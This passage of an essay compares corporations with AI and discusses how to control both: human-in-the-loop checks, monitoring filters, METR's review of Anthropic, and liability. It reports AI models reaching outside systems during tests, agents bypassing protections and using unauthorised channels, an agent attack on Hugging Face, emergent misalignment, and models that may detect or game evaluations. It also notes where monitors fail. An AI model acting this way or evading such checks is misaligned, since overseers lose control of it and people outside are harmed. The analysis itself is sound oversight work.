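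The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups meet that stronger condition. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. A company's sales forecasts, targets and staff can play these roles. If social scientists cannot explain a firm's behaviour without treating it as an agent, List says, they have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, the same kind of reason physicists have for believing in electromagnetic fields. Pedestrians on a street do not qualify, and neither do workers on strike, because one can explain their behaviour person by person. List suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence, which gives Davies's phrase strong philosophical support.

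Voting provides part of the reason not to explain a firm person by person too. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) discusses three judges who must order a retrial if there was either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds the first, another finds the second, and the last finds neither. A majority rejects each ground, yet two of the three judges favour a retrial. When a decision requires every condition to hold, a majority can accept each condition while most members oppose the decision. Suppose a board has agreed to launch a product if and only if it is safe and there is demand for it.

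| Invented example | Is it safe? | Is there demand? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To be consistent, the board has to overrule a majority on at least one question. It could vote only on the premises and approve the launch because it follows from them, even though two of the three directors oppose it.

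Suppose the product must also be legal, and B and C think it is but A does not. All three directors now oppose the launch, each for a different reason. But each condition still passes by two votes to one, so a board that votes on the conditions will launch the product. This is a small example of Davies's claim that a group can make a decision that none of the people involved intended, and it requires no group mind.

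The example proves only that such decisions are possible. A director who foresaw the result could prevent it. If A believed the product was safe but voted "no" on safety, the condition would fail and there would be no launch. Anyone who then treated the board as an agent that believed the product unsafe would miss the real explanation, which is that A voted tactically. The case for group agency is therefore stronger where people answer separate questions without seeing what decision their answers will produce. In a large firm, engineers may sign off on safety, the sales department on demand and lawyers on legality, without any of them ever voting on the launch.

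### Ways of summarising the world

The statistician Cosma Shalizi compares markets and bureaucracies with AI but refuses to call any of them intelligent. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he argued that the Singularity, the moment when technology transforms human life beyond prediction, was the industrial revolution and was over by 1918. In his account, it left behind markets and bureaucracies, vast systems for processing information that treat people with indifference. Shalizi accepted that these systems have a "drive" to expand, but thought "purpose" was too human a word.

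The political scientist Henry Farrell extended the comparison to democracy and language models. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, likens the apparent mind in such systems to the pointer on a Ouija board, which many hands move without any one of them controlling it. He says that people who describe markets as artificial intelligences are wrong in the same way as people who call language models intelligent. Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, suggest that the mistake is so common because large systems are hard to think about, so people imagine them as characters, as they do in stories.

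Farrell and Shalizi give the fullest version of their view in *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They begin with Herbert Simon's observation that people have too little mental capacity for the world they live in, so they settle for good-enough solutions and build institutions to help. Those institutions rely on "coarse-grainings", simplified representations that discard most of the detail. Prices, census categories and opinion polls are examples, and so is a language model, which summarises the patterns in an enormous body of text. Any such summary raises the questions of what it leaves out and who gains from that.

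In nineteenth-century Chicago, for instance, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking scheme worked against them.

In the essay, Farrell and Shalizi mainly argue against the idea that AI could replace bureaucracy. On this view, orders get distorted as they pass down through layers of officials, whereas AI agents would carry them out exactly. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials do much more than carry out orders. An American job-creation agency of the 1930s had to choose between helping the unemployed at once and stimulating the economy, and these aims could not be measured on a common scale. An optimiser needs someone to decide how much each aim counts, which is the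 political question that officials and politicians were already arguing about.

They also argue that statistical models achieve good average performance by doing worse in rare cases. An official who meets an odd case may come to understand the rule better, while a trained system may apply its existing categories with high confidence. A model that summarises thousands of public comments may pick up every common complaint and miss the one letter reporting a new problem. People will also manipulate the summaries. Chinese provincial officials already manipulate the growth figures they report to their superiors, and they could also write documents to get favourable summaries from a language model.

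Farrell and Shalizi do expect AI to be useful, for example to translate between the jargons of the American armed services or piece together information scattered across many offices. Their "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy that uses AI will be harder to control than its supporters hope or its critics fear. The argument about competing aims seems right however capable AI becomes. The argument about rare cases is weaker, because it shows that models will have blind spots but not that these will be worse than an official's.

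### How Davies differs

Farrell and Shalizi are the closest of these writers to Davies, and they cite him on how central banks monitor an economy through a few statistics such as inflation. Their coarse-graining is much the same as his attenuation. They would presumably object to his calling a corporation an artificial intelligence, but he already denies that it is conscious, so much of that dispute is about the term. A more serious difference is that Davies mostly treats lost information as damage to the organisation. In Chicago, the elevator owners profited from the loss of information and so had good reason to keep the grades as they were, and more feedback does not help much when the people who receive it benefit from ignoring it.

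Stross and Chiang fear a machine that pursues its goal too well. Davies agrees that a single overriding goal is dangerous, but the machine he describes loses information and goes wrong under stress. If a company became much better at understanding the world, Davies would expect it to notice trouble earlier and correct itself, while on Stross's account it might just become better at lobbying. The 2008 financial crisis looks more like the failure Davies describes, and the car industry's success in reshaping cities looks more like what Stross fears. Davies has less to say about firms that are well informed and adaptable but harm people outside them.

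Davies's version has the advantage of not depending on any forecast about AI, so Alexander's reply to Chiang hardly applies to it. Davies says that people should have started worrying about runaway AI two centuries ago, but he does not claim that computers are harmless.

### Staff, speed and copying

Corporations, unlike software, have human staff, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to the press. A photograph in Jacobin shows Coxon, who had left Anthropic, testifying before a New York City Council committee in October 2026. Stross's answer that firms can replace their staff is incomplete, because people who leave can still testify. The objection also counts against Chiang, because a corporation that lacks insight may employ many people who have it.

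The objection that human staff can refuse orders does less damage to Davies. People can refuse only what they can see, and in the invented company where engineers, sales staff and lawyers each sign off on one condition, nobody sees a decision they could refuse. The Schiphol workers could see what they were doing to the squirrels and still obeyed. But Davies's account depends on human staff in another way, because he regards middle managers as the brains of the firm. Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has written that a chief executive's orders get distorted at each layer of management, and that AI agents will instead obey in unison. A firm run that way would carry out good orders more faithfully, but it would have fewer people who could recognise when an order was bad.

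The difference in speed between companies and AI is a problem mainly for anyone who uses the history of companies to predict what AI will do. Governments eventually made cars safer, but seat belts were still not standard in the 1950s. The law can be too slow even for companies. Stross notes that the European Union's rules on website cookies arrived in 2011, when newer methods of tracking were already widespread, and that the European Court of Justice did not rule that Uber was a taxi service until December 2017, when the company was eight years old. A society that needed decades to restrain car makers may not be able to restrain something that acts in hours. The difference in speed therefore affects any lesson Davies draws from companies about AI, but not his diagnosis of companies themselves.

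Runciman's comparison is weakest on copying. He thinks modern states and corporations are like machines because people can reproduce the same blueprint in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. But he also says that no two are identical and that transplanting them is harder than it looks. A copy of a program is exact and ready at once, while a company opening a new branch has to hire and train people.

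For Davies, the inexactness has a benefit, because different people notice different things. Suppose, with invented figures, that three clerks read the same complaint and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing what matters in it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. Three copies of a program that misses only 10 per cent of such complaints, but always the same ones, have a 10 per cent chance of all missing it, even though each copy misses half as many as a clerk does. The gap would be smaller in practice, because real clerks share training and habits, so their mistakes are not fully independent, and copies of a language model can give different answers to differently worded questions. But a firm that compared the program only with a single clerk would not see the gap.

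## What the argument implies for controlling companies and AI systems

Somebody above both the clerks and the program has to compare them, and Davies's remedies for firms start at that level. He wants to put a higher-level system over any maximiser, restore the channels that carry bad news upwards, and limit debt-financed buyouts.

### Remedies for firms

A higher-level system can stop the maximiser. In the invented hotel group that saved money on cleaners, it might be a board committee with the power to reverse the cut. The committee would have to look at something besides profit, such as how long guests wait for a room, or it would approve every cut that raised profit. Such a committee could also make the firm less profitable. If the earlier firm with three acceptable plans had one, and it picked the safer plan worth 8.5 million over the one worth 10 million, the firm would give up 1.5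 million. Shareholders can find that sum in the accounts, which don't show any accident the safer plan prevented. It is also unclear who would oversee the committee. In Beer's model the chain ends with System 5, the organisation's identity, which leaves open who gets to define that identity.

Beer proposed an "algedonic" signal for bad news, named from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It is an alarm that bypasses the intermediate layers of management. The hotel clerk with no room to offer could raise one, and if nobody had fixed the problem within a week, it would go to head office. But head office could receive too many alarms to read. Suppose 1,000 arrive each week, five of them matter, and a director has time for 50. If the director chooses at random, they will see one that matters about once a month. Someone has to sort the alarms first, which is also attenuation and carries the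 same risk of discarding information that matters.

Limiting debt helps a firm survive a bad year without cutting its research. The indebted firm in the earlier example owed 80 million in interest and made only 70 million. If a rule had capped its interest at 50 million, it would have had 20 million left after paying interest and would not have had to cut research. But such a rule would also block some buyouts that remove waste, and a manager with little debt may spend badly the money that would have gone to interest.

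The committee probably depends more on the debt rule than the rule does on the committee. A listed company that gives up 1.5 million a year for reasons investors cannot see will have a lower share price, and a bidder with enough borrowed money can buy it and abolish the committee.

### When a system outgrows its controller

Davies (2026), in *nice way and nasty way*, a newsletter post of 2 December, asks what a controller can do when the system it controls becomes more complicated. He derives three options from Ashby's law. The controller can make itself smarter, make the system simpler, or give up trying to control it at that level of detail. Getting smarter sounds nice but may be impossible. Simplifying sounds dumb, but Davies says he would call it industrialisation. Many people who claim to be getting smarter are really giving up, for example when they hire professional managers and delegate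 to them.

He adds that, under this law, the complexity of the system and the capacity of its controller will come into balance whatever people choose, and that they can only influence whether this happens "the nice way" or "the nasty way". This seems too strong. Ashby's result shows that a controller with too few responses cannot hold the outcome steady, but not that anything must then collapse. In the table of six disturbances, two responses left three possible outcomes, and a controller could continue like that indefinitely if all three were tolerable, or if somebody else suffered the bad one.

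The post is a sketch for a theory of history and never mentions AI, but one can apply its options to AI systems. A developer could build better monitoring, which would make the controller smarter, or cut its models off from the internet, which would simplify the system. A government could instead ignore how the models work and make the developer pay for any damage. Simplifying can take little effort because one measure, like the roof in the earlier example, can handle many disturbances. Disconnecting a cable, for instance, blocks every possible attack over the network.

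### Agents as office macros

Davies wrote directly about AI in September. In *a bad tool always blames the workman*, Davies (2026) explains AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, by comparing them with macros, the recorded command sequences office workers use to automate chores in Word and Excel. He credits the underlying idea to Cory Doctorow, Cal Newport and Ben Recht.

Davies imagines a macro that emails a friend for help with writing macros and shows Davies the reply. He then extends it to run any code in the reply and, if the code fails, to send the output back to the friend and ask again. If that friend runs out of ideas, the macro tries another, and if a friend suggests splitting the job into steps, it sends a separate query for each step. By now the macro is running code that nobody has checked, and an incompetent friend or a practical joker could wreck the computer. Davies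 argues that if a chatbot replaced the friends, the macro would do "neither more nor less" than an AI agent does.

This changes where to look for something to regulate. AI companies tend to treat agents that go rogue as a failure of alignment, to be solved by making better models. Davies compares this to telling the IT department that he needs friends who don't play jokes, when the obvious remedy is to stop running macros he doesn't understand. In his view, the rogue agents so far went through too many cycles without returning to a person who could supply the necessary context. He takes from Ashby the principle that AI should amplify the intelligence of a human who sits in the loop and checks things. He admits that the remedy isn't quite so simple, because the world has no IT department and banning agents completely would sacrifice far more than banning his macro.

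The analogy shows where controls can go. A rule can limit which code an agent may run, or how many steps it may take before a person checks its work, without anyone having to settle what the model is "really" like. But the analogy understates the importance of the model, which grows as models become cleverer. A practical joker who can read the macro may write a reply that gets round its restrictions, and *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) mentions reports of agents bypassing protections and using unauthorised communication channels.

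There is also some tension with Davies's account of the corporation. A firm is largely people sending one another requests, trying out the answers and asking again, and he calls that an artificial intelligence. By the same standard, a macro attached to a chatbot is a decision-making system too.

### What a person can check in a day

Keeping a human in the loop works only if the human can keep up with the AI's output. In another newsletter post, *The Most Important Number*, Davies asks how many words of that output a manager can check in a day. The answer depends on the work. As a rough example, suppose a manager checks 50 words a minute, including time to look things up, and can concentrate for four hours a day. The manager can then check 12,000 words, which is 1 per cent of the output if the manager's agents produce 1.2 million words a day.

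Whether 1 per cent is enough depends on how often a fault occurs. If the manager picks passages at random, the chances are as follows.

| Times the fault occurs in the day's output | Chance that the manager sees it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find bad habits, but it is very unlikely to find a single disastrous act. For that, the manager needs a barrier that stops the act or a filter that picks out the relevant passage.

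Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published real figures for a filter of this kind. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The simple barrier of cutting off internet access would have prevented this if it had been in place.

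Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. A person working 1,800 hours a year would need 85 years to read those at one minute each. Anthropic had Claude review them instead. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

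That is some reassurance, but less than one might infer from the figure of 481 million. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four of these one time in sixteen, and the people who designed this search already knew what the four looked like. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so an incident of another kind might leave different traces. The reviewer was also a Claude model checking Claude models, so the earlier worry about copies sharing a blind spot applies here. In the terms of Davies's December post, the company has both made itself smarter and delegated, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of each it has done.

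### Correcting a firm and correcting a model

Governments have long been able to use the courts to fine companies, award damages against them or break them up. A fine works on a firm that pursues profit because it changes what is profitable, though, as at Fox, it can leave the firm's target in place. An AI model has no money to lose, so a fine for what it does falls on its developer, who then has a reason to change the model.

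A model's developer can retrain it and can run the same model through thousands of test cases, changing one detail at a time. Nobody can do either to a company. A regulator can't, for example, rerun 2006 with a more cautious bank to see what would have happened.

However, retraining can go wrong in unexpected ways. In *The Misaligned Organisation*, a post of March 2026, Davies compares failing institutions with the best-known example, "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training on bad code makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per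 cent of the time, including statements that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6 per cent.

In one control, the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The replies contained the same flaws, but the broad misbehaviour almost disappeared after training. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

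Applying this finding to companies is speculative. Staff who must mislead customers to meet one sales target might become dishonest about everything else, and a bank's unrealistic profit targets might lead to misconduct even in departments without those targets. But Betley and colleagues could compare copies of one model that differed only in their training data, whereas a firm's staff changes. Honest people may resign and dishonest ones apply, so the firm could become worse without any individual becoming less honest. Separating the two explanations would require following the same employees over time. Still, the experiment is a practical warning to institutions that a supervisor who checks only the task where the bad training happened may miss most of the damage.

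Tests can also be unreliable because the system being tested may notice them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the tests of alignment. A higher-level system that relies on such tests has the same problem as a head office whose unit managers have learned which figures it reads.

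### METR as an overseer

METR, which evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, spent part of autumn 2026 reviewing Anthropic's assessment of its own models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's August risk report runs to 186 pages and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in one of the company's classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

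Another section of the report covers the risk from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if people can tell when it has been crossed, and METR could not say for certain whether this one had been, despite seeing a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data.

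The terms of access show how much an overseer can depend on the company it oversees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In November METR had much wider access for a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and could say that redactions had occurred.

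Outsiders therefore got the verdict without much of the information it was based on. Cotra thinks this holds back the whole field, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody can develop standards from judgements they can't examine. Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, since publishing research secrets could speed up the race that METR is worried about. But the redactions mean the company decides which information gets out.

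In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the industry, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR itself discloses the social ties and says it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Despite these connections, it has publicly suggested that Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's own warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor has the legal power to force a bank to change, whereas METR can detect and report a problem but cannot make anyone stop. METR is therefore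 a channel for bad news, but not yet the higher-level system that Davies wants over a maximiser.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that policymakers should oversee how companies develop and test AI. They point out that the incidents of summer 2026 involved models that the public could not yet use, so rules about released products would have come too late.

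### Who answers for an autonomous system

If a firm or a model makes decisions that no person intended, calling it an intelligence may excuse the people responsible. This objection applies to everything Davies says about artificial decision-making. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, raises it about AI companies, using Davies's own concept to call superintelligent AI "the ultimate accountability sink". She argues that talk about what the technology might decide to do leaves less room to discuss what its makers are choosing to do with it now.

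Houser's main example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the world. Houser thinks OpenAI built a weapon and then presented it as a mysterious creature it had discovered. She sees "suspiciously lax" security behind the story of a machine acting on its own, and she wants people to keep asking why OpenAI had switched the safety off.

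She is right about the question, but her argument does not show that the danger is exaggerated, and she grants that the attack was a strong demonstration of a dangerous technology. The alarm also did little to absorb complaints, as an accountability sink would. By her own account, it got more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation.

The objection has a fairly direct answer in Davies's fundamental law, which ties accountability to the power to change a decision. OpenAI may have been unable to predict what its agents would do at each step, but it could change what they had access to, how long they ran and who was watching. Davies says much the same of anyone who keeps feeding an unpredictable function its own output and then says nobody could have foreseen the result: "Of *course* you couldn't!" On this view, unpredictability is a reason to hold the maker responsible for the decision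 to run the system.

Companies have tried versions of the excuse in court. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describe a suit against Character.AI by the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that product-liability law did not apply because the company offered a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument and let the case continue, without deciding whether the company was liable.

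British regulators take a similar line. Neely quotes an official at the Information Commission's Office, the data protection regulator, as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) reports that in November the four main digital regulators told companies launching agents to talk to them "early and openly". So far the data regulator has made enquiries and obtained commitments, but has found nobody in breach, and it concedes that current ways of training models fit awkwardly with the law. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports making AI companies pay for damage but objects to treating this as a substitute for regulation. Companies also pay damages only after the harm has happened, which is little use if the harm is very large.

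Inside a company, the usual advice is to name one human owner for each agent. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that this can shift the blame to the nearest employee, who approved the system but didn't design it and has little power to stop it. The title comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who used the phrase for people who take the blame when an automated system fails. By Davies's law, such an owner is not accountable, just as the workers at Schiphol were not. To make an owner accountable, a company has to give that person the power to switch the agent off and enough time to find out whether they should.

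As Davies words it, though, the law has a gap. If accountability extends only as far as the ability to change a decision, a company can escape it by building a system it cannot stop, and nobody would be accountable for what that system does. The natural fix is to apply the law to the earlier decision to release the system. The developer could have changed that decision, so it remains accountable for it and for what followed.
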